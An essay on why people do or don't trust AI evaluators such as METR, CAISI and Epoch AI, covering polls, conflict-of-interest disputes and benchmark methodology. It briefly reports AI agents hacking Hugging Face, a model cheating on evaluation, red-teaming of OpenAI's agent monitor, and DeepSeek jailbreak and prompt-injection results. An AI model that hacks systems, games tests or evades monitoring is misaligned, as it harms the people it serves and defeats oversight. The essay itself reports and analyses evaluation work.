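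A reader who knows nothing about an evaluator's funding may still have a view of the evaluator's outlook. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) studied how people decide who counts as an expert. They showed about 1,500 American adults the photograph and credentials of the same invented scientist, who had a doctorate and a post at a leading university. Half of the participants read a book excerpt in which he called a risk serious, and half read one in which he played it down. Participants then rated whether he was a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert.

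The answers depended heavily on participants' values. When the scientist described climate change as an established danger, people with egalitarian and communitarian values were more than 70 percentage points more likely to call him an expert than people with hierarchical and individualistic values. When he described the evidence as unsettled, people with hierarchical and individualistic values were more than 50 points more likely to call him one. The gaps were smaller for nuclear waste disposal.

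One can defend these participants too. Someone with good reasons to think the climate is warming has some reason to doubt a scientist who denies it, just as a patient would doubt a doctor who denied that smoking causes cancer. But this defence applies equally to both groups, so it can't resolve their disagreement. If the pattern holds for AI, an evaluator's reputation for expertise will partly depend on its conclusions. A report of serious danger would make METR look more competent to people who already fear AI and less competent to people who don't.

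A related experiment, reported in *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2010), suggests a partial remedy. Americans read arguments for and against vaccinating schoolgirls against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cervical cancer. The arguments came from invented experts whose appearance and publications hinted at their values. Readers disagreed most when each expert took the side expected of someone with those values, and less when the experts swapped sides.

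Business readers who aren't worried about AI might find a warning about it more persuasive from Accenture than from METR, even if the text were identical, because they would see Accenture as speaking against its own interest. Nobody has tested this, and AI risk may not divide people along the same lines as vaccines or the climate. But the critics who object to evaluators' links with effective altruism do seem to reason this way.

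### Labels on AI products

The closest experiment on AI tested certification labels. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302. A label showing that an AI system had passed an audit raised people's trust in the system and their willingness to use it, especially where the stakes were high. Interviewees also had concerns that a label did little to address, such as how well the system performs.

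This shows that people respond to the existence of an audit, but not that they care who did it. No known experiment from 2024 to 2026 varies the tester of an AI system while keeping the result constant. Such an experiment would be cheap to run. Researchers could attribute the same paragraph of test results at random to OpenAI, to an evaluator that OpenAI pays, to METR or to CAISI. They would need an alarming version and a reassuring version, to see how readers treat findings that go against the named tester's interest.

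### Polls on who should test AI

With no experiments to cite, advocates of outside testing mostly cite polls. Fathom, an American nonprofit, asked people whom they trust to ensure that AI has guardrails, and published the answers in December 2025 as *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action*. Gallup, working with a think tank called the Special Competitive Studies Project, asked who should run the tests. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) dates those results to September 2025. Three polls from 2026 covered policy: AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

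| Poll | Sample and date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fathom | 2,036 interviews, 28 August to 4 September 2025 | Whom do you trust "to ensure that AI is developed with proper guardrails"? | Independent experts 56%, AI companies 50%, federal agencies 42% |
| Gallup | US adults, September 2025 | Who should conduct safety tests and evaluations? | Independent experts 72% |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, 10 to 11 June 2026 | Should government or companies lead on safety standards? | Government 62%, companies 24% |
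| Verasight | 1,690 adults, July 2026 | Should the most powerful systems need independent review before deployment? | 89% in favour |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 1,202 adults, 24 to 27 September 2026 | Should developers have to meet "independent safety standards", even if this slows development? | 86% in favour, 9% against |

Several pollsters with different methods found large majorities for outside checks, so the general preference is very likely real. It's much harder to say what people want, because none of these questions defines "independent". Fathom's full wording was "independent subject matter experts, including those from groups representing the public interest", which might have made one respondent picture a university professor and another a consumer group. The polls don't show whether people would consider Accenture independent while Anthropic pays it, or METR while it relies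 on free access, though real disputes are about questions like these.

Quinnipiac asked about standards and didn't mention evaluators. A developer could meet an independent standard by testing its own model and publishing the scores. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, described the same result as support for independent safety "benchmarks", which is an even narrower term. Citing the 86% as public support for third-party evaluators goes beyond what respondents were asked.

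Fathom's figures are also less favourable to outsiders than its summary, which says Americans trust independent experts "far more than government or industry". The experts' lead over AI companies is only six points overall and one point among Republicans, 56% to 55%. Fathom also asked about "non-profit organizations", without the word "independent" or any mention of expertise, and 51% trusted them, almost the same share as trusted the companies. These answers suggest that much of the public's goodwill depends on the words "independent" and "expert", and that a nonprofit such as METR or Transluce would first have to persuade people that the words apply to it.

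Small changes in the question also change the answers a lot. Half of Fathom's respondents trusted AI companies to ensure guardrails, but only 24% of Quinnipiac's had some or a lot of trust in the companies' leaders. Part of the difference may be a real change in opinion, because the polls were a year apart and OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The difference is probably also partly because people think worse of executives than of companies. Respondents trusted government less than the companies in Fathom's poll but much more in the AI Policy Institute's. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports on a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favoured caution but there was little agreement on who should regulate AI.

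### Fathom's stake in the answer

The figure that most directly concerns evaluators comes from Fathom, the least neutral pollster. It is about independent verification organizations (IVOs), bodies that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems against set criteria. Fathom's *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)* reports that 67% of Americans had a positive impression of IVOs and 17% a negative one. Kalkar and colleagues cite another Fathom finding, that 70% consider IVOs "an important first step".

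Fathom calls IVOs a key part of its work on governance, and in April 2026 it issued a press release applauding a Virginia law on them. Philanthropists fund it, and it takes no corporate donations, so the conflict comes from its beliefs rather than its funding. By the standards that people apply to AI evaluators, readers should still know about this tie, and the favourable result is the one they would expect.

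The tie doesn't make Fathom's numbers false. Its figure for trust in independent experts isn't obviously inflated, since it is lower than Gallup's figure for wanting them to run tests, though the questions differ. The 67% is more doubtful, because Fathom describes an IVO as an "independent, expert-led organization" and most people had probably never heard of one. Respondents who accepted that description were assuming independence and expertise, which a real IVO would have to prove. The answers would be more informative if Fathom told respondents who pays the IVO and who can revoke its licence, and then asked again. Fathom seems aware of the general problem, since its *Americans Want Trust, Accountability, and Independent Expertise as AI Guardrails* acknowledges that standard polls tend to produce easy agreement on abstract principles. Fathom presents its later survey as an improvement on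 such polls, and its *AI Governance* again found independent experts and nonprofits to be the most trusted.

### What specialists ask for

Smith, McKenzie and Jones (2026) surveyed experts for their *IVO Study Report*, prepared for a Virginia legislative commission. The respondents ranked technical expertise as the most important condition for credible verification. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the respondents saw IVOs as useful mainly for high-risk uses of AI, where harm would be "severe or hard to reverse", or where existing oversight falls short. They rated a mixture of IVOs and other mechanisms at least as highly as IVOs alone for catching real harms.

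Specialists have an interest in saying that specialist knowledge matters most, but the earlier arithmetic on careless evaluators partly supports their view. Some respondents may have ranked independence lower because they took it for granted in an organisation with "independent" in its name, rather than because they thought it unimportant.

The quickest way for evaluators to gain competence is to hire people from the leading developers and work closely with those companies' staff, but both make an evaluator look less independent. If the public judges evaluators by their independence and specialists judge them by their competence, the same decision could make an evaluator more credible to specialists and less credible to the public.

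### Whether stated trust predicts uptake

No study has shown that people who say they trust an AI evaluator go on to act on its findings. The polls measure general trust in types of organisation, without presenting a finding or tracking what respondents do with one. Even the experiment by Kesselheim and colleagues recorded only what doctors said they would prescribe, and because the drugs didn't exist, nobody could check their actual prescriptions.

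The medical evidence gives some reason to expect a gap between what people say about conflicted sources and how they judge actual findings. The Dutch psychiatrists' attitudes towards the drug industry contrasted sharply with their judgements of the actual summary. The Incidental Economist notes that most doctors say they would discount research from conflicted sources, yet in one earlier study information about conflicts made no difference to how likely doctors said they were to prescribe a new drug. If trained readers with a professional duty to weigh evidence don't follow their own stated rule, a poll respondent who has never read an AI evaluation may not either. A person who tells a pollster that they distrust AI companies may still use ChatGPT every day, and may well believe OpenAI when it reports that its own model is dangerous.

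Public opinion can still have an effect even if nobody reads a report. Kalkar and colleagues link legislators' growing support for IVOs to public demand, citing the Fathom and Quinnipiac polls as evidence. If that link holds, the polls help explain why governments want evaluators to exist, but they are little evidence of whether a developer, a judge or a voter would accept an unwelcome finding from one.

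## Disputes over nonprofit evaluators

Poll respondents who wanted independent evaluators didn't have to decide which organisations qualify. Critics of METR argued about that question in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outsiders lasting, employee-like access so that they could verify its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He gave METR as an example of a suitable evaluator, compared the arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to it immediately.

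Objections came quickly from people who wanted opposite things. On 14 September the commentator Kevin Bass called for a congressional investigation. In a post on X, Bass (2026) described METR as part of a "regulatory capture machine" that spreads fear of AI and then gains from policing it. Two days later the newsletter writer SE Gyges complained of too little regulation. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) wrote that the plan looked like an attempt to evade oversight, because METR was too close to Anthropic and had no power over it.

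### The charges against METR

METR refuses money from AI companies but accepts free tokens. Gyges argues that these are as good as cash, since they are the companies' main product. METR doesn't dispute the facts, and says in its description of its funding that it uses the tokens for "evaluations, research, and engineering". The charge is weak for evaluations, since nobody can test a model without using it, but stronger for engineering. If METR's programmers use a free model to write their own software, the company supplying it covers an expense that METR would otherwise have to pay. METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, said that several companies gave METR free access for research even when it wasn't evaluating anything for them. Gyges thinks the tokens are worth millions of dollars, and METR calls them "significant". A figure for each company would let readers compare the gift with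 METR's budget.

Gyges's argument about funders starts with Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Its main donors have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works there. Open Philanthropy funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off. Coefficient Giving later funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to end up at METR, but admits to having no proof.

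According to Bass, Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, holds more than $7.7 billion in Anthropic stock, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier. He argues that METR and the groups around it can't risk disrupting that growth, and that METR is therefore "on Anthropic's payroll".

The claim that METR has a financial incentive to be lenient toward Anthropic is overstated. Besides donors with a stake in Anthropic, METR's funders include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and UK AISI. The incentive is also indirect, because a lenient report would benefit METR only if it raised Anthropic's value, the donors with a stake gave more away as a result, and some of the extra money reached METR.

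Still, the sums are so large that even a diluted incentive could matter. If Bass's figure is right, a 1% rise in Anthropic's value would add $77 million to the foundation's holding, more than seven times the RAND grant. METR says in *Why donate?* that it cannot accept gifts "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", but that rule doesn't cover this case because an investor is not an employee.

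Staff movement is easier to document. Curi reported that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. METR's founder wrote that it has to hire people who might otherwise work at the leading developers. A recruit from Anthropic may still feel loyal to former colleagues, but will also know where to look for problems.

METR itself disclosed, in a passage that Gyges quotes, that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it worked from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges appreciated the candour but thought that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

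Curi also reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. That answers the charge of a formal conflict of interest, but it won't satisfy anyone who objects to how closely connected the whole field is.

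Gyges's complaint about size has little to do with neutrality. METR has told the press that it employs about 35 people, and Gyges doubts that more than a tiny fraction of them evaluate models. Anthropic employs thousands. It eventually brought in six METR employees, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Six people can investigate a few well-chosen questions but can't monitor a company of that size. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors suggested that they could, which invited Gyges's objection.

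The last charge, that Anthropic can dismiss METR at any time, may be the most serious, although Gyges treats it as the least important. Nobody disputes it, and disclosure doesn't fix it. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, who works for the government. METR does have one advantage over American bank examiners, which is that it can publish its findings, while they keep most of theirs confidential. But Anthropic can also limit what METR publishes. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

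Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois will require large developers to undergo yearly third-party audits from 2028. This may remove some of the developers' choice over evaluation, but a developer that can pick its own auditor could still replace a critical one.

Gyges also blamed METR for not correcting Amodei's comparison. METR had been saying since 2024 that it wasn't an auditor, but that was before anyone proposed to put it inside Anthropic. On 25 September Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's technical staff, came close to a correction in an essay published in a personal capacity, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra worried that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature, because companies don't make structured claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try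 to escape human control. If Cotra is right, neither METR nor an evaluator with no ties to anyone could do a bank supervisor's job.

### Disputes over METR's results

The case against METR in September rested on who its staff and donors were. Gyges praised its professionalism, and neither Bass's post nor Curi's article identified an incorrect METR result. The charges also imply opposite errors, since METR would understate risk if it were protecting Anthropic but overstate it if effective altruists ran it.

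In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in an Anthropic risk report and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. That finding should reassure people who suspect METR of leniency, but not those who suspect it of alarmism, since they would have expected it to criticize the report.

Bass's theory would explain either a reassuring METR report, which protects the value of the stock, or an alarming one, which creates hype for Anthropic's models and support for regulation. No METR report could therefore count against the theory, and it gives no basis for deciding whether to adjust METR's estimates up or down.

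Other critics challenged the results themselves, mostly over method. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's best-known measure. METR treats the time a person needs for each task as exactly known, although some times come from only a few attempts and others are guesses. Allowing for this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals for the models' time horizons by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the horizons' doubling time, which forecasters care about most, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

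*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticizes the same measure more harshly, objecting that it has too few long tasks and enormous confidence intervals that METR's chart hides. It also accused METR of failing to test two popular coding tools, until a reader pointed out that METR had tested both and found no difference. The post had described METR's work as valuable from the start, and a METR employee replied to it. The people in these exchanges didn't need to know who funds METR, because they could check the claims on both sides.

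flyingpenguin's *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down* argued that METR was presenting a sixty-year-old problem as a new one, though it didn't deny that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated. METR had concluded that proper validation needs deep access to a company's systems, which flyingpenguin saw as a way to secure a permanent role for evaluators. METR does stand to gain if people accept that claim, but the claim is probably true, so the motive alone is a poor reason to reject it.

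There is no sign that anyone who had relied on METR stopped doing so. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with Accenture and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. The criticism may have led Anthropic to involve more organisations, but a deal as large as Accenture's, announced within days of Bass's post, was probably in preparation before the post. OpenAI also kept working with METR. In October METR's *Updates* reported that a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new weaknesses.

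This is a weak test of whether the charges did damage. Anthropic and OpenAI can judge the competence of METR's staff directly, and developers have little reason to object if an evaluator is too friendly with them. Legislators and the public have more reason to object, but nobody seems to have measured whether the dispute changed their view of METR's reports.

### Who funds and staffs the AI Evaluator Forum

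In November the argument spread from METR to the whole field. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, had published an open letter on embedded evaluation, demanding among other things that companies rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman looked into whether the Forum's own members met that description.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps the links between AI companies, charities associated with effective altruism and the Forum's twelve members. Bak-Coleman found a recurring pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. For example, Page Hedley, who runs the Forum member Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and later directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled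 funds also support METR. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser at Transluce. Bak-Coleman notes a few exceptions, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, and says that he relied heavily on AI to build the map and would welcome corrections.

Bak-Coleman then applied a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which asks staff to imagine publishing every detail of a conflict and consider whether a reasonable person with no connection to METR would then have "materially less trust in the assessment". He asked readers to imagine that the companies are BP and Shell, the charity is called "Carboniferous Giving" and the evaluators are called "Cleaner Futures", a group few people would trust.

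The comparison is persuasive about the appearance of bias, but less so about actual bias. Readers distrust the imaginary charity because they assume it wants the oil business to prosper. The donors behind AI evaluators profit when AI companies grow, but they also pay for much of the research and journalism that warns of AI catastrophe, which is what Bass objects to. These interests conflict, and a map of who is connected to whom can't show which is stronger. Bak-Coleman would probably accept this, since he says his point is about the structure and its legitimacy rather than anyone's intentions.

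Some Forum members answered by referring him to AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations. He replied with named cases that he thinks its disclosure checklist fails to catch. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, gives these examples:

- METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic involved an evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic.
- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR, which then credited him in a report that evaluated OpenAI, without listing his recent employment in the checklist.
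- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk that AI could manipulate people's opinions, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o.
- Goodfire became an assessor for OpenAI in November 2026, although OpenAI's rival Anthropic had invested in it in April 2025.

The first case is the most troubling, because someone who wants a job at a company has an obvious reason not to annoy it. METR disclosed the conflict, which is how Bak-Coleman found it. But METR could have kept that person off the assessment, which would have done more than a disclosure that leaves readers to guess at the effect. In the Goodfire case, by contrast, Anthropic would, if anything, prefer a harsh report on OpenAI, its competitor, though Bak-Coleman doesn't know whether Anthropic still owns part of Goodfire or has any say in what it does.

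All four examples concern ties that an evaluator had or failed to disclose. None of them identifies a result that the tie distorted.

### Monoculture and the shortage of skills

A group of evaluators can go wrong even if each of them is honest. Bass calls the network around Anthropic an "ideological monoculture", a term from farming, where one disease can destroy a field planted with a single crop. Evaluators who have learned from the same people and worry about the same things are likely to overlook the same dangers, so a second opinion from within the group adds little. With the neutral evaluator's error rates from the earlier worked example, two "safe" verdicts lower the chance of danger from 30% to about 2% if the two evaluators make their mistakes independently. If they always make the same mistakes, the chance stays at about 9%, where it was after the first verdict.

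A shared outlook among evaluators also affects which risks anyone tests for. Kalkar and colleagues observe that plans for independent verification organisations concentrate on catastrophic risks from the leading models and mostly neglect ordinary harms, such as those from a model that screens job applicants. They warn that this young field is open to "industry and ideological capture" and recommend that evaluators not decide alone which risks deserve regulation. That would help with the choice of risks, but not with evaluators' shared blind spots about the risks they are told to examine. Kalkar and colleagues themselves work for evaluation organisations, some of which could gain business from a broader remit.

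The field's usual defence is that it is small and its insiders have the skills. The alternatives that Curi lists give this some support. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models, which would make the reviewers competitors rather than friends. A former Trump adviser proposed the programmer John Carmack, who is famous for his work on video games. But there are some experts outside this group, and they ask different questions. The contractor Booz Allen already evaluates AI systems for clients, and its head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained that many existing evaluations ignore questions such as how often a model introduces security flaws into software.

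The shortage explains why evaluators and developers know each other so well, but it doesn't make the evaluators' findings more believable to outsiders. It is also partly a shortage of access. Embedded assessment gives evaluators better information but makes their findings harder for others to verify. ErnestScribbler could check METR's time horizons because METR publishes its data, and AI wrote nearly all the code for the analysis. Nobody outside could check the evidence that METR saw inside Anthropic and had to leave out. The more an evaluation depends on confidential evidence, the more readers have to rely on the evaluator's reputation, and the more its friendships and funding matter to them.

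### Critics who want stronger action against the companies

Some of METR's harshest critics share its fear of catastrophe. On LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss the risks of advanced AI, they argue that evaluators help the companies they test. In their view, testing a dangerous model helps only if somebody has to act on a bad result, and for years no law required that, while evaluators drew money and talented people away from the campaign for such laws. They also argue that the tests shift the burden of proof, because companies may carry on until an outsider shows that a model is dangerous, rather than having to show that it is safe. The critics add that companies get free testing and a better reputation from evaluators who depend on them for access.

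Defenders reply that regulation now exists in California, New York and the European Union, and that legislators find it easier to require tests that somebody has already developed. They would also rather judge evaluators by their decisions than by their personal ties. Critics answer that most of those decisions are made in private, so personal ties are some of the only evidence available. That is a fair reason to examine ties, though they justify suspicion more than a firm conclusion.

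According to this criticism, even an accurate report could do harm if it made a reckless project look supervised. The dispute is also some evidence against the idea of a monoculture, since people with much the same fears disagree about whether evaluators should exist.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, launched FrontierMath in November 2024. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems, kept unpublished so that models couldn't learn the answers in training. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of them. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch's paper did not acknowledge OpenAI's support until Epoch added a note after this announcement.

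In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained on LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who had written problems for Epoch's benchmark didn't know about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, confirmed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. A contract had prevented Epoch from saying so until around the launch of o3. OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the material, but only verbally. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, said that six major contributors had told her they were unaware that OpenAI would have exclusive access, and that most of them weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known.

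These critics did question a particular result, o3's score, which would mean much less if the model had seen the problems in training or if OpenAI had used them to tune it. Nobody showed that either had happened, but the suspicion was specific enough to test. Epoch admitted that it should have pushed harder for permission to tell the contributors, and promised to explain funding and access to them from the outset in future. It also published the terms, under which OpenAI owned 300 problems, and prepared another 50 whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch ran its own test and measured a score of about 10%. This gave readers a number that OpenAI hadn't produced, though it didn't prove the earlier score false, because OpenAI had used a different version of the model and probably more computing power.

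OpenAI continued to report FrontierMath scores for later models, including GPT-5, so the dispute didn't end the benchmark's use. Epoch AI now lists its larger donors in *Funders*, which shows grants from Coefficient Giving of $70,000 for FrontierMath in March 2025 and $22.7 million for general support in October 2026. This may reassure readers who distrusted Epoch because of OpenAI's money, but it would give those who accept Gyges's argument about donors with Anthropic shares a new reason for doubt.

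## Disputes over government evaluators

Critics of government institutes often suspect them of serving national interests, whereas critics of METR pointed to its donors. The US government openly wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones, and it has asked CAISI, its testing body, to measure their lead.

### The first report on DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek: R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. For comparison, it also tested OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), some of them public and others built by CAISI with universities and federal agencies.

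NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models did worse than American models on almost everything. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than V3.1, DeepSeek's best. With a common jailbreak to get past its safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. GPT-5-mini matched V3.1 at about 35% lower cost, as Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

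Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested only three foreign models, all from one company, which is too few to support a conclusion about foreign AI in general. The jailbreak results do support a warning about those three models.

Part of the safety gap may come from how the models were tested. Ticong reported that CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from their downloadable weights. It couldn't have done the same with GPT-5 or Opus 4 unless OpenAI and Anthropic shared the weights, so it presumably used those companies' own services, including any extra filters. That is a fair comparison for a business that plans to download DeepSeek, but it may make DeepSeek's own app look less safe than it is.

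The administration also chose some of the questions. In its AI Action Plan, it told CAISI to check Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", a passage that the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) quoted in a letter to Lutnick. V3.1 repeated misleading claims of this kind in 12% of its answers in Chinese and 5% in English, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. The test did not penalize models for repeating Washington's misleading claims, so its results could all be correct and still give a lopsided overall picture.

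### How CAISI arrived at "eight months behind"

CAISI published its next major DeepSeek report on 1 May 2026, estimating that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. It used a method from school testing, where examiners estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers. CAISI treated models as students and tasks as questions. If a model has capability θ and a task has difficulty δ, its chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability and gives 50% when capability equals difficulty.

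CAISI calculated scores from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, using a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. CAISI found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months old, while DeepSeek's own figures showed it level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

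Most of the disagreement comes from three of the nine benchmarks CAISI used to compare the models. The scores below are from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). The last column follows from CAISI's rule, which weights the five subjects equally and the benchmarks within each subject equally.

| Benchmark | Subject | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 32% | 46% | 20% |
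| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 20% |
| PortBench, private | Software | 44% | 60% | 10% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 74% | 79% | 10% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 72% | 10% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90% | 91% | 10% |
| Three mathematics contests | Mathematics | 96–97% | 92–95% | 20% |

V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on the first three, which make up half the total weight, and is close or ahead on the rest. Someone who thinks hacking and abstract puzzles should count for less than 40% of the total would probably calculate a smaller gap, even if they found no error in CAISI's work.

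One objection is that outsiders can't inspect two of the nine test sets. CAISI keeps PortBench private, and the ARC Prize Foundation shares its ARC-AGI-2 set with only a few parties. As with FrontierMath, the secrecy keeps models from learning the answers in training, but it also means readers have to trust CAISI's description of what PortBench tests. PortBench carries only a tenth of the weight, though, and without it V4 Pro would still be well behind on two other benchmarks. The hacking score seems a bigger weakness. It has twice PortBench's weight, and CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the hacking tasks and estimated its results on the rest statistically.

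CAISI took some precautions against the suspicion that it had picked tests DeepSeek would fail. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to show that it was running the model properly. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report and has an obvious interest in a small gap, so its two-month figure deserves more suspicion than CAISI's eight-month figure.

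Another objection concerns CAISI's cost comparison, which left out American models that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro or charged significantly more per token, the unit of text by which developers bill. This left only GPT-5.4 mini. The comparison therefore doesn't show how V4 Pro's cost compares with GPT-5.5's, though including the more expensive models would probably have made the American side look worse. Even so, V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. That finding went against the interests of CAISI's department, whose secretary had declared American dominance, and it reversed the cost result from the previous September.

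Estimates from outside government are similar to CAISI's. In January 2026 Epoch AI put the average Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months. Khanna's letter, written in August after the Chinese company Moonshot had released its stronger Kimi K3, cites experts who put it at three to six months. The size of the gap depends on the date, the models and the tests, so these estimates don't really contradict each other. Patriotism therefore can't have distorted CAISI's figure by much, if it did at all.

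It isn't obvious which way patriotism would bias the results, because a government could want a wide gap to boast about or a narrow one to justify funding or urgency for a race. The doubts about weightings and private tests are easier to settle, because CAISI could publish the scores with other weightings and let an outside team run PortBench.

### Why CAISI's position invites doubt

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick replaced the US AI Safety Institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said in the Commerce Department's announcement that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards" and that CAISI would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation. CAISI would also be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. Its two jobs can conflict, because reporting a bad result for an American model is part of evaluating American innovation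 but does not help enhance it.

CAISI tests American models under voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its existing partners, Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers often give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to NIST (2026), which makes its tests more informative than any a member of the public could run. But a company that dislikes the results can presumably stop cooperating. DeepSeek can't withhold its models in this way, since anyone can download them. CAISI therefore depends on developers' cooperation only for the American models it compares, which gives it a reason to be more careful about revealing American companies' secrets or offending them than it is with DeepSeek.

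Hatheway (2026) concluded in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that CAISI's security tests may be rigorous but "are not independent of industry influence", citing the agreements and the contact-point role. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, said the same partnerships are why American developers trust CAISI's experts. Both may be right if developers care more about competence and the public cares more about independence.

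During 2026 the White House became a larger source of doubt than industry. In April it removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that officials had realised Burns had worked for Anthropic. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had led alignment work at OpenAI, so a past job at a developer was apparently not disqualifying in itself. This weakens the defence that the removal was caution about a conflict of interest. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July.

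By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and still had no permanent head. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) feared that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Its annual budget was $10 million, about an eighth of UK AISI's.

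Officials had already told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to a June Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Budd asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", partly because its reports had exposed security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

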